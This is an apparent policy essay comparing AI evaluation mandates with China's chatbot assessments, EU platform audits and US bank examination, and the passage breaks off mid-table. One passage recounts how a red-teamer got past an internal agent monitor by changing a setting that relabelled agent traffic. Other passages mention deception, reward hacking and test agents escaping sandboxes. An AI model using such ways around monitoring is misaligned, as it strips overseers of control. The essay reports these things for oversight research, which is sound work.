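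Liu and colleagues can't say what caused the pattern either. The American models also refused requests that mentioned China more often, although no Chinese assessment applied to them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Training data and general caution therefore account for some of the effect. But the gap between requests set in China and in a foreign democracy was 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, and regulation probably explains much of the difference.

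### The EU's yearly platform audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* shows that the auditor must assess compliance with the Act's entire third chapter and with any codes of conduct the company has agreed to follow.

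Many of the duties in that chapter are procedural, such as giving users reasons for removing their posts and handling complaints. The chapter deals with speech mainly in Articles 34 and 35, which require companies to assess "systemic risks" from their services and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The listed risks include illegal content and negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health and fundamental rights. Freedom of expression is one of those rights, so a platform is supposed to consider the harm from removing too much content as well as too little.

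Suppose a video platform finds that posts with a false polling date are spreading before an election and stops recommending them. The auditor would check whether the platform had assessed the risk properly, whether the change worked as claimed and whether it also reduced the reach of accurate posts about voting. She could do most of this without ruling on individual posts. But to decide whether the measure was effective and proportionate, she would need some view of how much false material was too much and how many lawful posts the platform could reasonably stop recommending by mistake.

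In practice the company supplies much of that view. The accounting firm Deloitte, which has a commercial interest in such audits, explains in its *Internet Regulation Updater* that the audit rules dropped any suggestion that auditors should replace management's criteria with their own. Auditors can still comment on the company's benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes disclosure of these company-defined benchmarks as useful and calls for auditors, regulators and civil society to push for improvements after the first round.

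The EU rules are firmer about time and disclosure. Under the Commission's rules on EUR-Lex, the period each audit covers must start no later than the end of the previous one, so a company can't leave out a month that would look bad. OpenAI had more freedom when it agreed the dates for the Hugging Face investigation. Platforms must also publish their audit reports. They can remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full one.

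### What X's audit found

X (2025) published an 86-page audit report covering the social network from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The report describes the auditor's tests and gives a separate conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each part of the law. According to the text of the rules on EurLexa, "positive" means that the auditor is reasonably sure the company complied.

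Article 21 of the DSA requires platforms to tell users that they can take disputes over a platform's decisions, such as the removal of a post, to an outside body. One part of the audit covered this requirement. The auditor's conclusion was "positive with comments", and X's *2025 BDO Audit Implementation Report* (2025) shows that the auditor recommended no changes because X already had a process for this. This part of the audit protected speech, since an outside body gives users a way to challenge X's moderation.

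The overall result was worse, with negative opinions in 19 of the 21 reports published in the 2025 round (Compact, 2026). Only the video site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments, so X was among the 19.

One negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that broke a rule on advertising records would get the same overall opinion as one that had ignored risks to an election, so readers need to see the conclusion on each duty. An auditor can't force a company to adopt her recommendations, but the company must explain why if it doesn't. The Commission can also open its own case and impose fines.

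### Does the Act export censorship?

*The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a staff report by Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, argues that the DSA compels censorship worldwide and infringes Americans' freedom of speech. Their follow-up in February 2026, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), claims that the Commission used more than 100 private meetings since at least 2020 to press platforms to change their rules. Because platforms often apply one set of rules everywhere, a change made to satisfy the Commission could lead a platform to remove an American's post.

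Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the allegations "Pure nonsense. Completely unfounded", according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU rejects ‘nonsense’ censorship charge from Trump allies* (2026). In Agence Europe's *United States slams European Digital Services Act*, a Commission spokesperson said that freedom of expression was a fundamental right in Europe and that the DSA protected it against the "digital giants". Democrats on the same congressional committee, House Judiciary, also disputed the first report. Their *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the Act's rules on illegal content to American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright.

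The Democrats' comparison answers only part of the charge. A duty to remove illegal posts is familiar in the United States, but "civic discourse" is much broader and includes plenty of lawful speech. A platform that fears a fine for doing too little may remove lawful posts to be safe. The Act's reference to freedom of expression discourages such removals, though probably less strongly if officials complain more often about posts left up than about posts taken down.

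The Republicans' evidence is more about private pressure than about audits. As in *Murthy v. Missouri*, outsiders can't easily tell which changes the platforms made to please officials. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) also cites the Commission's first fine under the DSA, imposed on X in December 2025. That fine concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading account verification, not X's decisions to leave lawful political posts online.

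### What AI safety audits have in common with each

China's assessment scores a chatbot's answers, while a DSA audit examines how a company handles risk. A false claim about an election would lower a Chinese chatbot's score. A DSA auditor would mainly check whether the platform had prepared for such claims and whether its precautions worked.

AI safety tests share much of their method with China's assessment. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model helps people make nerve agents also writes dangerous questions and counts how many the model refuses. She may add ordinary chemistry questions to catch a model that refuses too much. She could measure political obedience with the same software by changing the questions. But a bad result from METR or SecureBio doesn't block a model's release. Amodei's proposal for testing before release would add the power to block a release, which would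 make the procedure more like China's, although his four risks do not include political opinions.

The annual audit in Illinois has more in common with the DSA audit. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor, sets many of the standards and publishes a redacted report, and the auditor can't order the company to fix problems. But unlike the Illinois law, the DSA clearly gives officials the full report and a legal reason to ask about lawful political speech.

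The Chinese tests cover a model's answers to prepared questions, and DSA auditors check whether a platform complies with its legal duties. Neither regime has a close counterpart to METR's search for rogue behaviour at OpenAI.

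## Bank examiners and reputation risk: a mandate that widened

American bank examiners work inside the largest banks year-round, and Amodei cited them as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Examiners have overreached by pressing some banks to drop lawful customers, but they did too little about the serious problems they saw at Silicon Valley Bank.

### What resident examiners see and what they can order

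Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), a handbook for examiners, the OCC assigns examiners to work full time at the largest and most complex banks. The agency periodically moves the examiner in charge of each large bank to another post, partly to keep that examiner objective.

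Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. They read individual customers' loan files, and a bank can show them its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from others. At Anthropic, METR sees neither customer data nor legally privileged material.

Tarullo (2026) explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that regulators need people inside banks because they cannot directly measure a bank's chance of failing, the way an environmental agency can measure a factory's pollution. Banking rules therefore use substitutes, such as a minimum amount of shareholders' money to absorb losses. A bank can obey these rules and still become riskier. Early international rules required no shareholders' money for credit lines of up to one year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year.

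This part of Amodei's comparison holds up well. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe either. A developer can also follow its published safety framework while its agents find a new way around the monitoring software, and someone with access to internal records is much more likely to notice this.

Examiners also have powers that METR lacks. In the nineteenth century, the OCC's main legal power was to close a bank, which was usually too drastic, so examiners made informal demands backed by that threat. Congress later added milder powers. Since 1966 the agencies have been able to remove bank officials and order banks to stop unsafe practices, and since 1978 they have been able to impose fines.

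Much of the everyday pressure on banks comes from ratings. Examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on a scale called CAMELS, which covers areas such as capital, management and liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it). A bad score raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums. The agencies can also withhold approval for a merger, and Tarullo notes that banks may fix problems much more diligently when they are seeking that approval.

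The OCC's early history suggests that if an AI law's main enforcement power is an order to stop a model, officials might rarely use it and rely on private demands instead. Milder formal powers would give them an alternative, but the history of reputation risk shows that officials can use those as threats too.

### Why the findings are secret

The Freedom of Information Act exempts bank examination reports, and the banking agencies' rules generally forbid a bank from disclosing its own report or rating. An examiner who leaks confidential information can face prosecution. Formal enforcement orders are usually public, but most problems never lead to one.

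The main argument for secrecy is that a bad report could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Secrecy may also encourage bankers to speak openly. But it makes examiners' work hard to judge. According to Tarullo, the public usually sees that work only after a bank has failed.

The fear of runs is a reasonable argument for keeping bank examination findings secret, but it applies poorly to AI companies. Anthropic might lose customers after a damning report, but they could not withdraw its cash overnight as depositors can at a bank. Findings that would help attackers justify redacting passages, but not keeping the whole report secret.

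Examiners can also work effectively in secret because they can give banks orders. METR cannot give orders, so publishing its findings is its main way of putting pressure on a company. If AI evaluators accepted the secrecy of bank examination without examiners' powers, a company could ignore them with few consequences.

### From the bank's soundness to its customers

In 1995 the OCC began organising examinations around nine kinds of risk, including "reputation risk". The idea was sensible enough, since a bank that loses the public's trust may lose deposits. The FDIC added the term to its manuals in the same decade.

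To judge whether a customer might damage a bank's reputation, an examiner had to predict what the public would think of that customer. In *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), the OCC and FDIC admitted that they had never clearly explained which customers posed this risk or how banks should measure it. They also wrote that supervision had at times reflected the views of individual staff.

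Suppose a gun shop repays its loan on time and earns its bank $20,000 a year. An examiner has no reason to object on credit risk grounds, but if she is examining reputation risk, she can ask whether the bank has considered how the relationship looks. A bank awaiting approval for a merger worth millions may then close the account without being ordered to, and the shop's owner never hears about the conversation.

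The best-known episode is Operation Choke Point. In 2013 the Justice Department began investigating banks and payment processors that handled payments for merchants it suspected of fraud. The FDIC had already published a list of 30 kinds of merchant it associated with high-risk payments. The list put Ponzi schemes alongside lawful businesses such as ammunition sellers and payday lenders, which make short, expensive loans. Bankers could easily read it as a list of customers to avoid. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

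### How often regulators caused debanking

"Debanking" means closing a customer's account or refusing to open one, and the word usually implies that the reason was unfair. People disagree about how often regulators caused it. President Trump's executive order of August 2025 called Operation Choke Point "well-documented and systemic". The OCC and FDIC quoted the order in their rule, but the OCC's analysis in the same document refers to "isolated episodes" in which regulators "allegedly pressured" banks.

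The OCC counted how often reputation risk appeared in its "matters requiring attention", the written findings that tell a bank to fix something.

| Year | Main concern | Secondary concern | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.65% | 2.14% | 97.21% |
| 2017 | 1.50% | 23.96% | 74.54% |
| 2020 | 1.88% | 19.91% | 78.21% |
| 2024 | 0.65% | 14.68% | 84.67% |
| 2025 | 0.00% | 2.19% | 97.81% |

Examiners therefore often mentioned reputation but rarely made it the main issue. Fewer than 30 findings a year centered on it, at an agency that supervises about 1,000 banks. But these figures are a poor measure of debanking. The highest share came in 2017, the year Operation Choke Point ended, and the jump from 2016 may partly reflect a change in how examiners recorded their concerns. A finding that mentions reputation may also have nothing to do with a customer's politics, and the count would not include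 an examiner's informal remarks.

The FDIC said it lacked the information to count cases at the banks it supervises, and thought the rule's total economic effect was unlikely to be substantial. Its inspector general had reported in 2015 that the agency's part in Operation Choke Point was inconsequential. But a second report, in 2016, found that FDIC officials had pressed three banks hard to stop offering lawful loans against expected tax refunds.

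The OCC also cited a study by Kunal Sachdeva and colleagues, which found that banks under pressure may have cut lending to controversial firms or ended the relationship. The firms generally found credit on similar terms at other banks. That is reassuring when a campaign targets only a few banks, but the firms would have had fewer alternatives if regulators had pressed every bank.

Some commenters on the rule said that they or their members had lost accounts for political reasons, while others said the agencies had not shown that regulators were responsible. The agencies replied that the potential for abuse was reason enough to act. There is good evidence that officials sometimes pressed banks over lawful business, but nobody has a reliable count, partly because of secrecy and partly because banks also close accounts for their own reasons.

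### The limit set by NRA v. Vullo

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she issued letters urging these companies to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately suggested to executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

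In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. A regulator may criticise a group and punish insurers that break the law, as some had by selling NRA-endorsed policies. But she may not use her power over insurers to coerce them into punishing the group for its views. Courts decide whether she has done so by considering her authority, her words and whether the companies would reasonably have understood those words as a threat.

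The limit is clear in principle but hard to enforce. The NRA could point to public letters and describe a particular meeting. A shop owner who loses an account after an examiner's private remark probably has no such evidence, and the bank generally cannot show him the examination report. Even in the NRA's case, an appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from the claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

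The same limit would apply to an official who threatened an AI company with a bad safety finding unless its model stopped criticising her party. It would not normally apply to METR acting alone, because the First Amendment restricts the government and METR is a private organisation.

### How the agencies removed reputation risk

The OCC stopped examining banks for reputation risk on 20 March 2025. Its handbook still shows the old passages, struck through. The Fed announced a similar change in June and proposed its own rule in February 2026, citing "troubling cases of debanking" in its press release *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks* (2026). The OCC and FDIC turned their changes into a binding rule on 7 April 2026. It took effect on 9 June, according to Manatt's *Regulatory Prohibition on the Use of "Reputation Risk"* (2026).

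Under the OCC and FDIC rule, each agency "will not criticize, formally or informally, or take adverse action against an institution" because of reputation risk. The rule defines reputation risk as the risk that something a bank does, or fails to do, could hurt its public image for reasons not "clearly and directly related" to its finances or operations. The definition applies whatever an examiner calls the risk. "Adverse action" includes any negative feedback, so an examiner's informal remark about the gun shop would count.

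The agencies also may not "require, instruct, or encourage" a bank to drop or take on a customer because of the customer's political or religious views or protected speech. Banks can still choose their customers.

The rule is weak against disguised pressure. It bans action "designed to punish or discourage" lawful political activity, so a complainant would have to show what the official intended. One commenter wanted the ban to cover actions that had this effect, whatever the intent. The agencies refused because a legitimate order about a bank's finances might happen to hurt a particular group. That is a fair reason, but an official who gives a plausible financial explanation will be hard to catch.

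Opponents argued that examining for reputation risk helped catch predatory practices early. The agencies answered that the laws against those practices remain in force. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for CAMELS scores. This is useful evidence, although the CAMELS scores may already have reflected some of the same concerns.

Another of the OCC's tests gave much weaker evidence. The test used software to rate how subjective the wording of supervisory records was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Records that mentioned reputation averaged 0.41, and the others averaged 0.28. Subjective wording can describe a real problem, so the scores are little help in judging whether examiners were fair.

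### Silicon Valley Bank: seeing a problem and waiting

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It relied heavily on deposits too large for federal insurance to cover in full, and rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

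According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the bank's failure, in 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower its interest rate risk rating, but the bank failed first. They had rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting weak risk management.

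Examiners had found many other problems at the bank, and 31 of their findings were still open when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the press report *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The Fed had started work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but never finished it. An examiner can therefore have full access and identify the right problems but still achieve very little.

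In its review of how Silicon Valley Bank was supervised, the Federal Reserve blamed a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and sought consensus before acting, and a policy change after 2018 that reduced burdens on banks and required more proof from supervisors. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the review, although staff who had not supervised the bank carried it out, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Barr had held his post since July 2022, so he had some interest in a verdict that blamed earlier policy. Tarullo points out that the failings at Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed that spring continued under appointees of both parties.

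Regulators can stop examiners from meddling without making them hesitate. The 2026 rule restricts which subjects examiners may raise, whereas the earlier policy made them slower to act on any subject, including whether a bank could repay its depositors. An agency can forbid questions about a gun shop's politics and still let examiners act quickly on interest rates. But it needs enough staff to do so, and Tarullo cites a report that the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent.

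The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of deposits, and it responded partly by changing its assumptions so that the risks looked smaller. AI companies write many of their own tests and thresholds too, so an embedded evaluator would need to see earlier versions and ask why the company changed them.

### Where AI companies differ from banks

Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, who are public officials whose ratings have legal consequences. If METR started asking about Claude's political answers, the result would probably be an unwelcome report. The history of reputation risk is more relevant to the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, who would depend on a government official for their licences and could refer a developer to that official.

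Banks also fail often enough that the OCC could check whether its reputation ratings predicted failures, yet the category still lasted 30 years. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws describe, so nobody can check a category such as "alignment" or "harmful manipulation" in the same way. A vague category could last even longer in AI, because its supporters could always say that the disaster had not happened yet.

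Like bank examiners, evaluators who stay at one company for years may grow too close to it. In late 2013, a team of international experts led by former OCC official Jonathan Fiechter urged the OCC to move examiners out of the biggest banks, especially those who had been there more than five years. According to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*, the team wanted them to share offices with examiners from other banks and compare what they saw. Fiechter admitted that this would be difficult and costly, partly because examiners would have to fly in regularly.

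He also said that bankers liked examiners who knew what other banks were doing. AI companies fear that evaluators with such knowledge could pass secrets to competitors. A single public agency can move its examiners between banks under laws that punish leaks. AI evaluators are bound only by contract, and there are so few of them that regular rotation would soon send them to a competitor of a company they had evaluated.

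## Limits proposed for inspectors' mandates

American bank regulators stopped examiners from pressing banks over lawful customers by removing one subject, reputation risk, from the examiners' mandate. The same method could keep AI inspectors away from lawful speech, but most of the standards evaluators have helped write call for a broad range of subjects.

### Closed and open lists of risks

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. SecureBio describes the standard's rules on access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, disclosure of results, and sensitive information. These rules govern how an evaluator works, so they would suit a test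 of political bias as well as one of biological knowledge.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, is more specific about subject matter. It asks every frontier developer to let evaluators assess "AI risks, including" its models, significant incidents of real-world harm, and its practices in training, deployment and oversight. The word "including" means the list is not exhaustive.

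*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), recommends starting with three subjects inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that developers set up, describes the narrowest role in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

| Standard or proposal | What evaluators would examine | How firm the limit is |
|---|---|---|
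| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | AI risks, serious incidents and company practices | Open |
| Brundage and colleagues | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction | Four categories, each defined by examples |
| Charnock and colleagues | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, and alignment | A minimum, to be widened later |
| Frontier Model Forum | Evaluations and claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations | Narrow, and used "where appropriate" |

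The four categories come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the auditing paper. In each category, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Auditors could adjust the scope as issues emerged, which would help them follow up unexpected findings. But "unintended behaviour" could be read to cover almost any answer that somebody dislikes.

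Charnock and colleagues define alignment more narrowly. Their evaluators would look for concerning behaviour such as deception or reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores a model), neither of which covers a model's view on abortion.

Some researchers want much wider audits. At a 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker reported on, Deb Raji called for audits of entire "sociotechnical systems", meaning a model together with the people and institutions around it. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council wanted the law to protect people who test models for bias, discrimination and toxic output. Their case is good because a biased model can do a lot of harm without hacking into any system. But researchers can test a public chatbot for bias from outside the company, so the law could protect that research without giving embedded inspectors authority over the same subject.

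The best argument against a closed list is that nobody can list faults in advance. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of its system for monitoring internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it was no longer monitored. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

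However, even a short list of risks would have covered that fault if it had included "agents escaping the company's oversight". A mandate can fix the list of risks and still leave the inspector free to choose her methods and records. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer give evaluators any additional information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

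### Who finds and who decides

UK AISI considers the science of evaluation too young to certify that a system is safe. This is a strong reason not to let an evaluator's verdict automatically decide whether a model is released. Separating evaluation from release decisions also leaves the inspector without the bargaining power that a veto would give.

Charnock and colleagues propose that findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and then to a government body if they were still not resolved. The developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress.

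The drawback is delay, which was also the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. A deadline at each step would help. Without one, a company could discuss a broken safeguard with its board for months while its AI agents kept using unmonitored computers.

*Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes Fathom's model, in which governments set the outcomes that AI products must achieve and license private organisations to verify that they do. Developers who take part might get legal certainty, protection from lawsuits or insurance. If a pass brings protection from lawsuits, the verifier is also deciding who gets a benefit worth a lot of money. Because verifiers would compete, a developer could leave one that demanded blander political answers, but could also leave one that was strict about weapons.

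Court review mainly protects developers against officials who have the power to make decisions. Bills that would let officials veto a release differ in how soon developers can seek review. Review is less useful when an inspector only reports findings, since the company can usually respond to an unfavorable report by publishing its own evidence.

An order, a finding or the mandate itself can have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Suppose an inspector confirms that Harrow, the invented developer, monitored 91 per cent of its agents' activity in the spring. If Harrow gives its agents access to a new group of computers in June, the finding would lapse and customers could no longer rely on it. This would take constant work, because developers change their systems every few weeks.

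An expiry date on a law's list of risks would force legislators to defend each item again, which might have led them to drop reputation risk well before its thirtieth year. In a private contract, an expiry date helps the company, which can decline to renew with a strict evaluator.

### Published statements of scope and redactions

The Forum's letter asks evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the terms of the work. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, much as Anthropic has under its October terms, and the evaluator would say whether any cut was material to the conclusions. Canada's AI Safety Institute similarly makes maximum transparency the default in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

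A standard form would make omissions easier to spot. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes six headings: who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Its survey of existing evaluation reports found that most left out crucial context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access.

These statements limit inspectors as well as developers. If an inspector's published scope is "unauthorised actions by agents" and her report has a chapter on the model's jokes about politicians, any reader can see that she has gone beyond that scope.

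Fully disclosing what an inspector can and cannot access can itself reveal secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that confirming METR lacks access to something can give information away by exclusion. If METR announced that it could not see a particular unreleased model, competitors would learn that the model existed. Naming broad categories, such as customer data or model architecture, before the work starts avoids most of this problem because the list doesn't depend on what the inspector later finds.

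### Conflicts of interest and the auditors' auditor

Under the Forum's minimum conditions, a frontier developer must not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator must not accept any reward that depends on its findings. Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a sales partnership with Anthropic, which appears to break the rule against other significant commercial business.

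The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are too close to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he points to shared donors and people who move between these organisations. One is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

In his sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises the text of AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluation organisation. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister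 offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares.

Most of these gaps are easy to close. A rule could require evaluators to disclose job offers and any shares their close relatives hold, and bar them from joining a company for a year after assessing it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and companies, along with standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

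A company's power to refuse future access is much harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address it. A law that guaranteed access for a fixed term would weaken the threat of refusal, but a voluntary code can do little.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules also reduce the already small number of people who could serve as inspectors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past connections, and prefer that conflicts be disclosed and managed. That seems right for inspectors who once worked for a company, but not for those who hold shares in it or have an open job offer from it.

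Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then depend less on the companies they assess. They would still depend on the industry as a whole if the developers' own association controlled the fund, so someone else should choose who receives the money.

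Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would write standards for the government to approve and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Evaluators largely write their own rules. SecureBio helped develop the standard it follows, and staff from METR, Transluce and Apollo helped write the auditing paper. Having an outside body write the rules would correct this, but its power over accreditation could influence what auditors look for, much as licensing could under the FRONTIER Act. Its mandate therefore needs the same limits on subject matter as the auditors' mandates.

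### When an evaluator's own test goes wrong

Evaluators can also cause the kind of harm they look for. They often ask for a version of a model without its usual safeguards, as SecureBio does, to find out the worst it could do. Such a model may reach outside systems through a gap in the test environment, whether a developer or an evaluator built that environment. Evaluators had incidents of their own in 2026, involving test runs at UK AISI in July and misconfigured tests run by Irregular, an AI security company.

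Charnock and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a promise by the developer not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. An evaluator who went outside that scope would lose this protection, so she would have a strong reason to stay within it. But the promise binds only the developer. If a test agent enters a hospital's server, the hospital can still sue. A mandate should also require the evaluator to check the environment's isolation before a test, stop the test if an agent gets out, and tell the owner of any system it reached.

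Tests on live systems carry smaller risks. An evaluator attacking a company's monitoring software might set off false alarms or interrupt real work, so the company could tag her traffic and filter the alerts. It could also log which files she opens, to check whether any are unrelated to the review. But those logs may show the company which employee's tip she was following, so someone other than the managers under review should hold them.

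METR limits what its staff may say in public. They may compare two developers' models on a specific result, but outside official communication they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab comes close to some capability. METR also warns them that forecasting on public prediction markets can easily leak information. These restrictions are modest for people who know unreleased results, and they don't stop METR from publishing an unfavourable finding.

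### What a US state can make a company disclose

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. A company can therefore go to court to challenge a duty to publish a risk report, even if no inspector edits the report.

How strictly a court reviews such a duty depends on the kind of speech. If a law compels speech because of its content, the state must normally pass "strict scrutiny" by proving that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive this. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Court let Ohio require such advertisements to mention that losing clients might still owe other costs.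 Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if the duty reasonably relates to a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

California relied on that test to defend AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances. Platforms also had to report how many posts they flagged in each category and what they did about them. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

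X sued, and a district judge refused to block the law. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the reports on categories were probably not commercial speech, because they weren't advertisements and platforms had no economic motive to write them. They also revealed a company's opinions on disputed subjects, such as whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation.

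California called the law "only a transparency measure". The court replied that even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations just because some customers might want to know. The category reports probably failed strict scrutiny because the state could have informed users in less intrusive ways, such as by asking platforms whether they moderated a category without making them define it.

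The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether a state may require platforms to publish their terms of service and explain how they enforce them if the requirement does not mention particular kinds of content. It distinguished similar duties in Texas and Florida laws because those duties did not cover controversial categories.

A duty to report dangerous capabilities could therefore be easier to defend in court. Suppose a state asks Harrow how many of 100 set hacking tasks its latest model completed. Harrow can answer "37" without revealing an opinion. But if the state asks how Harrow defines political misinformation and how often its model produces it, the request closely resembles the disclosures AB 587 required.

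Harrow could still object to the hacking question. A report of test results isn't an advertisement, and Harrow might have no commercial reason to publish it, so a court could treat it as non-commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. The state would have a better defence than California had, because preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest and a count of completed tasks is close to the least the state could ask for.

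A duty to state a conclusion is legally riskier for the state than a duty to report a measurement. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence but described the pace of research differently, so a sentence such as "the risk is low" is hard to call purely factual. Illinois also makes developers publish the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities. In form, this is a little like asking a platform to define extremism. The subject is far less political, but *X Corp.* does not settle whether that difference is enough for a court to uphold the requirement. The ruling binds federal courts in California and eight other western states, but not in Illinois.

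Critics of the ruling's reasoning might still accept this distinction. Eric Goldman's blog argued in 2024 that the court should have focused less on what counts as commercial speech and more on how compelled answers distort a publisher's editorial choices. On that view, questions about a model's political answers are suspect because they press the developer to change those answers, while a question about hacking skill has no such effect on public debate. A commentary from the think tank AEI contrasts factual disclosures about obscenity and child pornography, which the First Amendment does not protect, with pressure over lawful speech. It also notes that Justice Clarence Thomas wants the Supreme Court to reconsider *Zauderer*. If it did, even duties to disclose plain facts could become harder to defend.

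### One clause, four requests

Suppose Harrow and an inspector agree on this closed clause:

> The inspector may examine whether Harrow's AI systems have taken consequential actions that Harrow did not authorise, and whether the evidence supports what Harrow has published about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. For these purposes she may see any record and question any employee. She may not assess the opinions a model expresses on lawful subjects, and she may not delay or forbid a release.

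An open version of the mandate would let the inspector examine "any significant risk to users or society" and would drop the exclusion for opinions. She then receives four requests.

| Request | Closed clause | Open clause |
|---|---|---|
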